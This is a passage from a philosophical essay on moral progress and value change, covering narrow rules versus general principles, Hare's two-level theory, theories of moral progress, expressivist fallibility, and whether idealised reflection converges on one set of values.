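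He also draws an analogy with science. Most people can guess how a vase will fall off a desk, but someone who knows the law of gravitation can predict how things will fall in places nobody has been. The analogy is weaker than it looks. Physicists trusted the law in unfamiliar cases because its earlier predictions had come true, but we have no agreed way to observe whether a moral principle is right about an unfamiliar case.

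The closest thing to such a test is the record of people who used the principles. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who died in 1832, supported equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalization of homosexual acts. But we may remember Bentham partly because his causes won. In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), the judge James Fitzjames Stephen, also a utilitarian, attacked Mill's case for the equality of women. Karnofsky treats the record as only suggestive, and accepts that it may reflect the sort of people utilitarianism attracts rather than the theory.

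The argument also supports moral systems in general more than it supports Karnofsky's. Catholic moral theologians derive many verdicts from a few principles and keep to them when they are unpopular, but their conclusions about sex and abortion are very different from his. Karnofsky does show that a person who never examines her neighbours' standards has no protection against their mistakes. He also compromises between his own system and common sense, and he doesn't let utilitarian calculations override his personal rules against deceiving people and breaking his word.

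### How many new cases does it take?

If Ruth's verdicts on present cases are right, the choice between her rule and Paul's view depends largely on future cases. Paul makes some mistakes that Ruth avoids, because he has to judge what is private and sometimes persuades himself that a letter is only a bill or that its owner wouldn't mind.

Suppose Ruth's narrow rule gives the right verdict in all familiar cases and half of new ones, while Paul's wider view gives it in 95 percent of both. If 5 of the next 100 cases are new, Ruth can expect to get 97.5 right and Paul 95. If 20 are new, Ruth can expect to get 90 right and Paul still 95. The wider view does better when more than 10 percent of coming cases are new.

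For the general condition, let q be the share of coming cases that are new. Let a be the share of familiar cases that the narrow rule gets right, b the share of new cases that it gets right, and c the share of either kind that the wider view gets right. Their expected scores are:

Narrow: (1 − q)a + qb = a − q(a − b)

Wide: c

As long as a is greater than b, the wider view scores higher when:

q > (a − c)/(a − b)

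The numerator is the accuracy a person gives up on familiar cases by adopting the wider view, and the denominator is the accuracy the narrow rule loses on new cases. With Ruth's and Paul's figures, the ratio is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. If c is at least as high as a, a single new case is enough to favour the wider view. If c is no higher than b, the wider view is never more accurate overall.

It is generous to assume that Paul does equally well on new cases, since nobody has tried his view on them. If he gets only a share d of them right, the condition becomes:

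q > (a − c)/[(a − c) + (d − b)]

With d at 0.7, the wider view needs more than 20 percent of cases to be new, twice as many as before.

Nobody knows b or d in advance, and q varies from one life to another. An emigrant meets many more new kinds of case than someone who stays in one village and one trade. People can also learn from new cases. After one embarrassing morning with her cousin's email, Ruth can add a rule about other people's accounts and stop making that mistake. The wider view is therefore most valuable when new kinds of case arrive faster than a person can add rules for them, or when even one mistake would do too much harm.

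### The case for staying narrow

The sums assume that Ruth's rule is only as good as the reasons anyone can give for it. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke argued that inherited habits contain more wisdom than the people who follow them can state. He thought each person's private stock of reason was small, so people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". Someone who keeps only the rules she can justify will lose much of that wisdom.

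People often know things they can't state. Cyclists, for example, keep their balance without knowing how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "everywhere it is the inarticulate which has the last word," a line John Flett quotes at the start of an essay on Polanyi and MacIntyre. Customs can work the same way. In *The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, Joseph and Natalie Henrich (2010) studied food taboos among pregnant and breastfeeding women in Fiji and found that the taboos ruled out the fish most likely to be poisonous. Many of the women gave unrelated reasons, such as that eating shark would give a baby rough skin. A reformer who abolished every rule that people couldn't justify would have abolished these useful taboos.

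But customs last because they help, or at least don't ruin, the people who keep them, and slavery lasted for thousands of years. A custom's long history is also evidence only about the conditions in which people tried it. Burke gives Ruth a reason to think that a is high in the calculation, but he tells her little about b.

A general principle is also riskier because one mistake can affect every judgment that rests on it. Some followers of Descartes believed that animals were machines without feelings. A person who combined that belief with the principle that only suffering matters would have lost every objection to cruelty to animals. A farmer with a separate rule against beating horses would still have had that rule. Resting many verdicts on a few well-examined principles, as Karnofsky advises, makes mistakes easier to find, but each missed mistake does more damage.

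If each of Paul's mistakes does four times as much harm as one of Ruth's, his 5 mistakes in 100 cases do as much harm as 20 of hers. She would make 20 mistakes only if 40 of the 100 cases were new, so the wider view does less harm only when more than 40 percent of cases are new. The threshold was 10 percent when we counted all mistakes equally.

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that justifying some values by a general principle could spoil them, even when the principle supported them. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he discusses an example from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which a man can save only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. Williams says that if the man saves her because she is his wife and also because it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped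 that the first reason would be enough. The wider view supports the right choice here, but a husband who needs it in order to choose seems to love his wife less than one who doesn't.

A defender of the wider view can say that the husband may simply act, without thinking about permissibility, and be able to justify it later if somebody asks. His wife may also be glad that his love has limits, and that he wouldn't kill a stranger to spare her a broken arm. This is a good reply about action, but Williams would still doubt that love remains the same when a person thinks it needs permission.

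Finally, people may adopt a wider view because it is persuasive, whether or not it is true. Taylor notes that doctrines of universal respect have attracted great numbers of people, often without conquest, but concedes that this alone doesn't show that they had good reasons. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), the philosopher R. M. Hare similarly complains that a novelist such as D. H. Lawrence can vividly describe a marriage in which fidelity leads to misery, and readers conclude that the principle of fidelity is wrong without asking how common such marriages are.

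How much Ruth should trust a persuasive argument depends on whether the case is familiar. Suppose her rule is wrong in 1 percent of familiar cases. She hears a persuasive argument against following it in 90 percent of the cases where it is wrong and in 10 percent of those where it is right. In 1,000 familiar cases, she will hear 9 persuasive arguments when the rule is wrong and 99 when it is right, so the rule is wrong only about 8 percent of the time she hears one. If the rule is wrong in half of new cases and she hears persuasive arguments at the same rates, that figure rises to 90 percent. She can therefore reasonably dismiss a clever argument for opening a letter, which is a familiar case, and take seriously an equally clever one about email, which is new.

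### Keeping both

Ruth could keep her rule for letters and use Paul's view for everything else. If 20 cases in 100 were new, she would expect to get all 80 familiar ones and 19 of the new ones right, for a total of 99, which is better than she or Paul would do alone. Even if she mistook one new case in five for a familiar one, she would still get about 97 right. The arrangement depends on her being able to tell new cases from familiar ones.

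Hare developed the best-known version of this idea. On the intuitive level of moral thinking, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, and feel bad when they break them. On the critical level, they consider the case in as much detail as they can and work out what would be best. Hare thinks they must then look for a verdict they could accept no matter whose place they were in, and that this leads to the same conclusions as utilitarianism.

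Hare imagines two extreme characters. The archangel has unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, so he can think critically about every decision and needs no rules. The prole, named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, can't think critically at all and has to get his principles from other people. Everyone is a bit of both. Most of us can't learn very complicated principles, often have to decide quickly, and easily convince ourselves that a convenient lie does no harm. We therefore need simple principles, but choosing them and settling conflicts between them requires critical thinking.

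Hare thinks people should judge a principle for daily use by the cases that are likely to arise. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 percent, a sensible driver always wears one. She can't know in advance which kind she will have, so the rare cases are no reason to drop the rule.

A principle is useful partly because of the feelings that go with it. Hare describes smuggling a young woman past the East German border guards in his luggage. He is sure he ought to lie to the guards, but he feels guilty when he does and thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. He refuses to call principles like the one against lying rules of thumb, because an engineer feels no guilt about ignoring a rule of thumb.

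Hare answers one of Williams's examples in the same way. A captain is about to have his henchman Pedro shoot twenty innocent captives, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor will shoot the other one. Nearly everyone recoils from shooting the captive. Hare says that they should, because a good upbringing teaches people to abhor killing the innocent, but that their reaction doesn't show that shooting would be wrong. However, if he can attribute every intuition against his theory to a useful upbringing, no intuition could ever count against it, and we lose a way of finding mistakes in our critical thinking.

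Another objection is that people can't keep the two levels separate. Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that loyalty and truthfulness involve valuing certain things for their own sake, while under the theory meant to justify them, those things are valuable only for their results. A person who believes the theory knows this even when she isn't thinking critically. When loyalty requires a sacrifice, she will be tempted to ask whether this is one of the cases in which it doesn't produce the best results. Hare's guilt at the border suggests that a feeling can survive a contrary judgement at least once, but it may not survive repeated ones over a lifetime.

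Hare can't prevent this by reserving critical thinking for conflicts between principles. He says that if we can question a principle when it conflicts with another, we can question it in any case, and that it is "mere intellectual sloth" to pretend otherwise. He also says that when to switch levels is not a philosophical question, because it depends on how far each person can trust her own powers of thought and character. But people who overrate their judgement will also overrate their fitness to switch, and they are the ones who most need firm rules. Ruth could protect herself a little by deciding in advance, when she has nothing to gain, which kinds of case she will think through afresh, and by asking someone other than Paul whether a particular case is one of them.

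## What would make a change of values an improvement

We could score Ruth and Paul only because we had stipulated which of their verdicts were right. When a whole society's values change, we have no set of right verdicts to check against, and the people who judge the change usually hold the values it produced. Most Americans now think their country improved when its people stopped wanting to ban interracial marriage. But people tend to approve of the values they grew up with, so they would probably think this whether or not the change was an improvement.

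A simple model shows how little the impression of progress proves. Suppose a society answers 100 moral questions yes or no, and in every decade each answer has a 5 percent chance of flipping for no reason at all. On average, the share of answers that the society had in common with its present self *t* decades ago is:

(1 + 0.9ᵗ)/2

Two hundred years ago, the society gave the same answers as it does today to 56 percent of the questions. That rose to 67 percent a hundred years ago and 80 percent fifty years ago. Its historians could call this rise moral progress, although every change of answer was random. Someone from two hundred years ago who could see the future would call the same changes decay, because agreement with her own values would fall from 100 percent to 56 percent.

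### The impression of decline

Many people today also think that morality is getting worse. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert tested this belief in *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), using about 12.5 million survey responses. They found 177 questions about moral change that pollsters had asked Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of these questions, most respondents said that morality had declined. People in dozens of other countries agreed.

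If they had been right all that time, people's reports about the present should have steadily worsened. Pollsters had also asked people many times between 1965 and 2020 how those around them were behaving at the time, for example whether others had treated them with respect the day before, and the answers hardly changed.

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two common biases produce the illusion of moral decline. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad. The emotion attached to bad memories also fades faster than the emotion attached to good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. If this explanation is right, the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know well, or a time before they were born. Further studies found that it did.

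These surveys are about everyday conduct more than values, and respondents judged it by their own standards. If people now take offence at remarks their grandparents would have ignored, steady answers could hide a real improvement, so the study doesn't establish that morality stayed the same. It does suggest that people can be confident about the direction of moral change for seventy years without good evidence. We therefore need a standard other than their confidence for judging it.

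### Getting closer to the truth

For a moral realist, a change is an improvement if it brings people's values closer to the moral facts. Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, thinks history provides evidence of such improvement. He argues that values have been moving towards liberalism for millennia, and fastest in the last two centuries. By liberalism he means treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals, and opposing needless violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country has outlawed slavery. In 1800 no country was a genuine democracy by modern standards, and now about half are.

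Huemer denies that this is a random walk. The changes on slavery, war, torture and women's suffrage all fit one coherent outlook, whereas flips in the model above would be unrelated. The changes have also gone in the same direction for centuries and reached nearly every society. He finds local explanations too narrow. Lincoln freed slaves partly to win a war, but that doesn't explain why every other country abolished slavery, or why women's suffrage spread in the same period. Huemer's explanation is that people are gradually discovering that liberalism is correct, much as astronomers in Egypt, Japan and France came to agree about how the Earth formed.

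But a trend can be non-random and still have nothing to do with moral truth. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that anti-realism explains the same history better. Inglehart's theory suggests one way it might, since growing security could loosen attitudes on many issues at once without involving any moral facts. Huemer considers a genetic version of this idea, in which people are predisposed to become liberal when safe, and replies that aristocrats were safe and rich but oppressed everyone else. However, aristocrats also had the most to lose from equality, so they are a poor test of how security affects people in general.

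The convergence is also less complete than Huemer suggests. He finds it difficult to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but many US states that once let first cousins marry now forbid it. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' differences over tolerance grew between 1981 and 2022.

Huemer has another argument that relies less on the trend. We would expect evolution and culture to make people favour their own group and approve of seizing other people's land. Belief in the equality of all people goes against these biases, so he thinks it is more likely to come from reflection. This is a good reason to trust some changes more than others, and anti-realists can accept it too. But a belief that goes against two known biases may still come partly from a third, such as the wish to appear generous.

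### Does the moral circle widen?

The best-known claim about the direction of moral history is that people care about an ever wider circle of beings. In 1869 the historian W. E. H. Lecky described concern spreading from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. The philosopher Peter Singer developed the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981).

In *The Narrowing Circle* (2012), the essayist Gwern Branwen objects that this history omits everything that has dropped out of the circle. Gods, spirits, ancestors and sacred places once had a claim on people's food and labour, and in much of the world they now have little or none.

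Defenders of the widening circle can reply that people stopped believing in spirits, which is a change in factual belief, not in values. That explanation fits a woman who leaves rice at her grandfather's grave because she thinks his ghost is hungry. If she learns that there is no ghost and stops, she still cares about the hungry as much as before. But her brother may leave rice because he thinks a family owes its dead remembrance, whether or not they can know about it. No discovery about ghosts would change his mind, so if his grandchildren feel no such duty, the family has lost a value. It is hard to say how much of the historical decline was a loss of values, because people who made offerings seldom had to ask which reason they were acting on.

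Defenders can also say that only beings who can suffer or enjoy their lives belong in the circle. By that measure the circle has probably widened, although the record on animals is mixed. Many owners pay for their dogs to have surgery, while farms raise tens of billions of chickens a year, mostly in crowded sheds. But the measure comes from modern values. A priest in ancient Rome could judge moral history by how well people honour the gods, and would find a long decline.

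A smaller moral circle isn't always a loss, either. *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress* discusses "proper de-moralization", in which people rightly stop treating something as a moral matter. It warns that some apparent cases may look worse once their long-term effects are clear. For example, where poor unmarried women can expect little support, it might be better on balance to keep a norm against having children outside marriage. To tell whether a change was an improvement, we therefore need to know who or what deserves a place in the circle, not just how large it is.

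### Solving the problems morality exists to solve

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposes a standard that doesn't require moral facts to exist in advance. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he describes morality as a social technology that our ancestors began to develop tens of thousands of years ago. They lived in small bands and cared about each other, but not reliably. When some members ignored others' needs, the band quarrelled and spent a lot of time making peace. Shared rules made these failures less common. For Kitcher, a change in morality is progress if it helps morality do this job better. Progress in this sense means reducing a problem rather than approaching a goal, so nobody has to know what a perfect morality would be.

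A society can have moral problems that its more powerful members don't notice. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher suggests finding them by asking which complaints would hold up in an ideal discussion, where everyone affected takes part, uses the best available information, and looks for an outcome they could all live with. The ban on interracial marriage was plainly a problem by this standard, since it is hard to imagine the couples it affected accepting it.

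One difficulty is that a society can also reduce conflict by teaching some members to want less, as when wives learn never to complain. Kitcher can answer that their complaints would come out in a full and fair discussion. But the standard then depends mostly on the discussion being fair, and the belief that everyone should take part as an equal is one of the modern values we are assessing.

Heng (2024), in *Moral change*, objects that accounts of moral history as problem-solving neglect conflicts between values. Acting on one value often means sacrificing another, which creates unforeseen problems. For example, letting young people choose their own spouses solves one problem, but their parents may lose the support in old age that arranged marriages secured. Kitcher could treat the parents' situation as the next problem to solve. But to call the change an improvement overall, he would have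 to weigh the young people's freedom against the parents' loss, and the idea of problem-solving provides no method for doing so.

### Judging how the change came about

People who disagree about which values are best may still agree on how values ought to change. The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann judges whether a change of values is legitimate by the process that produced it. In one of her examples, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same value, but Daniel directed the change himself and could have stopped at any point. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm keeps suggesting videos about it. Ammann thinks this case is neither clearly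 legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

A legitimate process can still have a bad result. A man could come to despise the poor through a series of free and careful steps, any of which he could have declined to take. Pressing a button that made everyone in the world oppose war would have a good result, but Ammann's standard forbids it as illegitimate unless the button somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for everyone involved. She accepts that her standard rules out some good changes, but thinks that abandoning it would risk much worse ones.

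Childhood is a harder case for her. Children don't direct the process that gives them their first values and can't easily leave it, but hardly anyone thinks all upbringing is illegitimate. Her standard seems more useful for limiting what adults may do to each other's values than for measuring improvement.

Karnofsky also appeals to process in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*. Readers had objected to his future-proof ethics, arguing that future generations will merely have different views from ours. He replies that he counts a change as progress only when we have good reason to, for instance because it results from better knowledge and reasoning. He doesn't believe morality is objective, but he cares what a future self who had learned and reflected more would think of his choices. He compares this to taste in art, which he considers subjective but still worth cultivating.

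This test answers the readers' objection, because a random flip would not count as progress. But it is easier to apply to a person than to a society, because a person has usually learned something after ten years, while views may spread through a population just because they sound kind or bring status. Such selection can produce good changes in one century and bad ones in the next.

### How an expressivist can be wrong

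Karnofsky calls himself a "quasi-realist". Philosophers associate the term with Simon Blackburn, whose position is more specific than Karnofsky's. Blackburn is an expressivist, and if moral claims only express attitudes, it is hard to see how anyone who makes one could be mistaken. *Fallibility without Facts* (Gamester 2022) explains this difficulty using the example of eating meat.

Suppose Lena thinks eating meat is wrong. She can call anyone who disagrees mistaken, because doing so only expresses her attitude again. But she also needs to make sense of the thought that she herself might be mistaken.

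Blackburn begins with qualities he admires in how people form opinions, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. If Lena admires them too, she will think that people who lack them often form bad opinions, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that she never lacks them herself. So when she thinks she may be wrong about meat, she means that she might give up her view if she became better informed, more imaginative and so on. By the same reasoning, she can regard a change in her values as an improvement if it came from gaining these qualities.

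The philosopher Andy Egan objected in 2007 that Blackburn's account leaves out one kind of mistake. On that account, for Lena to think her own view is mistaken is for her to think that some improvement to her outlook would change it. If her view would survive every improvement, she can't think it is mistaken. But if Viktor thinks eating meat is fine, and his view would also survive every improvement to his outlook, Lena can still think he is mistaken, because she disagrees with him. She therefore has to regard herself as immune to an error that Viktor could make, simply because her view is hers. Egan called this smug, using Blackburn's own phrase against him.

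Gamester's reply starts from a more exact account of improvement. Lena can change her outlook in a way that improves it by her present standards. Her standards may then change too, and she judges the next step by the new ones. Her improvement set contains her present outlook and every outlook she could reach in this way. The set favours a judgement if, from every outlook in it, she either already holds the judgement in a way that no further improvement would undo, or could improve until she held it that way.

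Egan's objection would succeed if Lena's set alone determined what was correct, so Gamester combines the sets of everyone whose outlook is reasonable. If Lena and Viktor are the only two such people, it is determinately correct that eating meat is wrong only if both their sets support that judgement, and determinately incorrect only if both support the opposite. If their sets support opposite judgements, the question has no determinate answer, just as there may be no answer to whether a reddish-orange colour is red. On this account, neither of them is immune to an error that the other could make.

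Lena does not have to treat every outlook as reasonable. If Viktor's is worse by her own standards, perhaps because he knows nothing about farming, she has a reason to trust her view over his other than its being hers. She could also be mistaken about who is reasonable, so Gamester makes reasonableness depend on what she would conclude after improving her outlook.

One objection is that this leaves too many moral questions without an answer. Gamester replies that the question about meat is indeterminate only if Lena and Viktor *could not* change their minds by improving, which takes much more than ordinary stubbornness. He suspects that people who find eating meat permissible always lack some information, sensitivity or coherence. If he didn't, he would be less confident in his own view.

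Lena still can't suppose that improvement itself would lead every reasonable person to a mistake unless she also supposes that expressivism is false. Gamester counts this in favour of his theory, because nobody could discover such a mistake by reflecting well. A realist would say the mistake is still possible.

A well-informed, consistent segregationist of 1950 poses a more practical problem if he would remain a segregationist through every improvement by his own standards. If his outlook is reasonable, the ban on interracial marriage was not determinately unjust. Most people would call it unreasonable because he is insensitive to the couples he wants to keep apart, but he may have his own idea of what sensitivity requires. Gamester assumes that we can identify qualities such as sensitivity without making a value judgement, and acknowledges that this is controversial. If we can't, we rely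 partly on our present values to decide whose outlook counts, which brings back some of the original circularity.

### Doubting one value from another

Blackburn compares examining one's opinions to standing on one part of a boat to inspect the rest. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Robin Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard discuss whether people can examine their values this way.

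Hanson argues that people acquire most of their values quickly and carelessly, from parents or films, so they should be open to doubting nearly all of them. They can begin by checking for consistency, such as by asking whether they make different choices in very similar cases. Callard responds that if he values consistency, he is using one value he isn't questioning to criticize others. Her example is loving to buy dresses but also wanting space in her bedroom. She can see that these conflict, but not which should take priority, and if she uses a higher value to decide, she isn't questioning that higher value.

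Hanson replies that beliefs are no different, because people can test a belief only by relying on other beliefs. Callard answers that Descartes at least claimed to have found a belief that nobody could doubt, that he was thinking, whereas no one claims to have found a comparable desire.

Hanson seems to be right that we can rely on one value while doubting another. A person could judge her ambition by her love of her family this year and do the reverse next year, so no value is permanently exempt from questioning. Conflicts can also make people rank values they had never compared. Hanson says he used to assume that liberty and a culture's survival went together, but became less libertarian after noticing that most cultures that survived in the past were not libertarian.

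But this method only detects conflicts, and the segregationist's values may all support each other. Callard similarly thinks that making one's values consistent won't change what matters most to a person. She thinks deeper changes come from adding to one's values. A person suspects that something is more valuable than they can yet see and works to appreciate it, and other things then matter less to them. Callard collected books in high school, but later she realized she cared about the ideas in them, and now she sometimes throws a book away after reading it.

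Hanson thinks adding and subtracting values are two descriptions of the same process. He came to care less about ordinary status partly because he found other things more attractive, and partly because the people he met who had it seemed to get little out of it.

Callard's approach has an advantage when an older generation complains that a younger one is letting something precious disappear. The young may have consistent values that give it no weight, so an appeal to consistency can't persuade them. But the brother who leaves rice at the grave could ask his grandchildren to come with him for a year and see whether they begin to understand why he does it. They would have a reason to go if they already suspected the practice was worthwhile. Coming to share his devotion wouldn't prove him right, though, because people can also learn to love things that don't deserve it.

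## Whether reflection leads to one stable set of values

Many philosophers think that whether a person is right to value what she has learned to love depends on how well she learned. They propose that her true values are her idealised values, which she would hold after improvements such as fuller information and longer reflection. Her present values could then change many times while her idealised values stayed the same. Gamester used a similar idea to explain how Lena could be mistaken about eating meat, but he could allow that some questions have no answer. Idealised values are useful as a target only if the improvements lead to a definite set of values.

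### From present wants to idealised values

The procedure starts with what a person wants and approves of now. It then supplies the information she lacks, corrects her mistakes in reasoning, and lets her reflect on whether her values fit together and whether she wants to keep them. The result is whatever she values at the end.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) used an imaginary adviser to define what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally right. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and homesick, and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. The adviser, Lonnie-Plus, is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and he never makes a mistake about how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so by this definition clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

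We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want if he were in Lonnie's position again, because his needs differ from Lonnie's. He has no use for a medical handbook, for example, but he might well want Lonnie to read one. Railton also holds that the fluids are good because of facts about Lonnie, such as his dehydration and his ability to get used to drinks he finds dull. Lonnie-Plus's wishes only reflect those facts and don't make the fluids good.

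Lonnie wanted to feel better all along, so this improvement corrects a factual belief without changing his values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes beyond correcting factual beliefs when he asks what a very powerful AI should aim at. In his example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Fred has also decided to kill Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred would want.

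For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky proposed consulting what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to who they would like to be, and had matured further together. An AI would act where these wishes agreed. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Before finishing his essay, Yudkowsky decided to leave such rules out of the starting procedure and let people's improved selves decide whether to adopt them.

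### One endpoint, several or none

A small model shows what could happen when someone reflects repeatedly. Let v be a person's values and R(v) the values she would hold after one more round of reflection. Her values are stable if another round would leave them as they are:

R(v) = v

Suppose we describe the values of a woman called Ines by a single number, w. This is the weight she gives to a stranger's interests when she gives a friend's interests a weight of 100. Her reflection might follow this rule:

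R(w) = 0.5w + 30

If Ines starts with a weight of 20, she moves to 40, then 50, then 55. If she starts at 100, she moves to 80, then 70, then 65. Either way she approaches 60, the only weight the rule leaves unchanged. Under this rule, everyone who reflects has the same idealised values.

Now suppose that people are most easily convinced by arguments for what they already half believe. Anyone below 50 moves halfway towards 20 in each round, and everyone else moves halfway towards 90. Someone who starts at 48 goes to 34, then 27, and approaches 20. Someone who starts at 52 goes to 71, then 80.5, and approaches 90. They start 4 points apart and end up 70 apart, and both final outlooks are stable.

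There may also be no stable weight. Perhaps whenever Ines puts her friends well ahead, she is struck by how much strangers suffer and jumps to 80, and whenever she gives strangers that much weight, she sees how she neglects her friends and drops to 30. She would then alternate between 30 and 80 for as long as she reflects. If R had no sudden jumps, at least one weight between 0 and 100 would be stable, but she might never reach it. Under the rule R(w) = 100 − w, for example, 50 is stable, but a person who starts at 30 goes to 70, back to 30, and so on.

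The proposal can still work with several endpoints if each starting point leads to only one of them. Ines and her neighbour would then have different targets. But stability alone is poor evidence that a person has reached her endpoint. A man who refuses to listen to any argument has stable values, whatever they are, so we also need some reason to think that each round of reflection is an improvement.

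### When the order of arguments matters

The proposal faces a more serious problem if the same person could end up with different values depending on what she hears first. Suppose Ines inherits some money and is undecided about whether to spend it on better care for her father or on medicine for strangers. She hears two arguments. The first is that love for particular people is what gives us reason to care about anything, so we should distrust reasoning that sets it aside. The second is that pain is equally bad whoever feels it, and that our feelings for people close to us are a bias, so we should not treat them as evidence.

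Each argument makes her distrust what the other relies on. If she hears the argument from love first, the impartial argument sounds like the cold reasoning she has learned to avoid, and in the reverse order the argument from love sounds like bias.

Love first: undecided → family first → family first

Impartiality first: undecided → everyone equal → everyone equal

By the end she has heard both arguments and knows the same facts either way. Both outcomes are stable, because hearing the arguments again changes nothing. Full information therefore does not determine which values she ends up with.

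Railton saw this possibility. He suggested that we could work out what a fully informed person would want by adding up many small changes in belief, but only if their order made no difference to the result, which he called a big "if". Some evidence suggests that order does matter, even to experts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts, and even which general principles they endorsed afterwards.

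One way to check whether a person's conclusions depend on the order in which she meets arguments is to try several orders. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor imagines a retreat with an AI adviser and unlimited time, where a person could run simulated copies of her younger self who read the same books in different orders. If the copies agree, she can stop worrying about order. If they disagree, she has learned that order affects her conclusions, but she still has to decide which copy to believe, and any copy she appoints as judge will also have heard the arguments in some order.

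### Can one adviser compare every life?

Lonnie-Plus only has to compare milk with water. To find out which life would be best for Ines, Ines-Plus would have to know firsthand what it is like to be a surgeon, a nun, a mother of five and many other things, and then compare them. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel argued that no single point of view could take all of this in. Ines-Plus would have to experience the lives, because reading descriptions would not be enough. But if she lived them one after another, her memories of earlier lives would spoil some later ones. A woman who has never imagined leaving her village may be content in a way that nobody who remembers ten years of surgery can be. Ines-Plus could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel saw no good reason to trust her reaction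 to so many at once.

Connie Rosati added, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it. A shy woman and a sociable one experience the same party very differently. To appreciate both experiences, Ines-Plus would need two conflicting characters. Whichever one she had while comparing the lives would affect her verdict, and without any character she would have no basis for caring about one life more than another.

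Railton's account can still work for small questions despite this problem. We often know how one more piece of information would change what someone wants, so an adviser can help Lonnie decide about milk without having lived other kinds of life. Railton also accepts that an adviser might find several options equally good, so more than one life could be best for Ines. And he thinks facts about Ines make a life good for her, so he can say those facts exist even if nobody could take them all in.

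That last reply is weaker than it looks. We can say what a mountain's height is without mentioning how to measure it, but Railton identifies the facts that matter by asking what the adviser would want. If no possible adviser could compare the surgeon's life with the nun's, it is unclear which facts about Ines would decide between them.

### Who chooses the improvements?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has emphasized a problem that would remain even if an adviser could compare every life. Suppose that a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments, but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. Ines is an altruist, and being fully informed seems to require having read the novel. After reading it, she would say that it had opened her eyes, but today she would call it brainwashing. In Lonnie's case, a medical fact shows who is right, but according to the proposal, what Ines should value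 depends on the result of the procedure, so we can't choose a procedure by checking whether it gives the right result.

It is hard to find a procedure for reflection that is best whatever anyone thinks of it. Full information is the natural candidate, because a person who has it has nothing more to learn about the world. But Ines's difficulty is often that two of her values conflict, and if the facts she has don't settle which should win, it is hard to see why more facts would. Other improvements plainly depend on values. For example, calm and anger at an injustice favour different conclusions, and someone has to decide which state of mind is ideal.

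If Ines chose the procedure instead, she might be torn about that too, or choose badly, like a member of a sect who wants to reflect only on approved books. Her choice of procedure would also become the one thing she couldn't be wrong about, yet she might sensibly doubt a method of reflection if it led her to conclude that she should abandon her father.

Using the idealisation procedure that a person would choose once idealised doesn't help either. This is circular, because her choice would depend on which procedure had idealised her. Far too many procedures would also pass the test, since someone brainwashed into egoism will probably be glad of it.

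The best reply is that the choice of procedure may matter less than these cases suggest. Perhaps all the procedures we would take seriously lead to roughly the same values. Even if they don't, their results may still overlap a great deal. Carlsmith accepts that none of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend his resources torturing cats, so doing that would be a mistake for him however we specify the idealisation.

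Yudkowsky measures the "distance" of an improved self by how hard it would be to explain its wishes to the present self. He would similarly let very distant selves forbid things more easily than demand them. If such selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that doesn't give us a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, though it may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it.

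These replies make idealised values useful for catching clear mistakes, but not as a fixed target for close decisions. Carlsmith thinks of his hypothetical selves as advisers and says, in a passage Gloor quotes, that they can't tell you what to value "unless you choose to let them".

### Would different people converge?

Even if each person had a definite target, those targets might differ. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to agree under reasonably good conditions. These people would have to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good, and also want to bring about whatever is best, even if it wasn't what they had been working for. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely. They write about the "correct" view, but MacAskill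 says in *Better Futures* (2025) that readers who don't believe in moral facts can substitute the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

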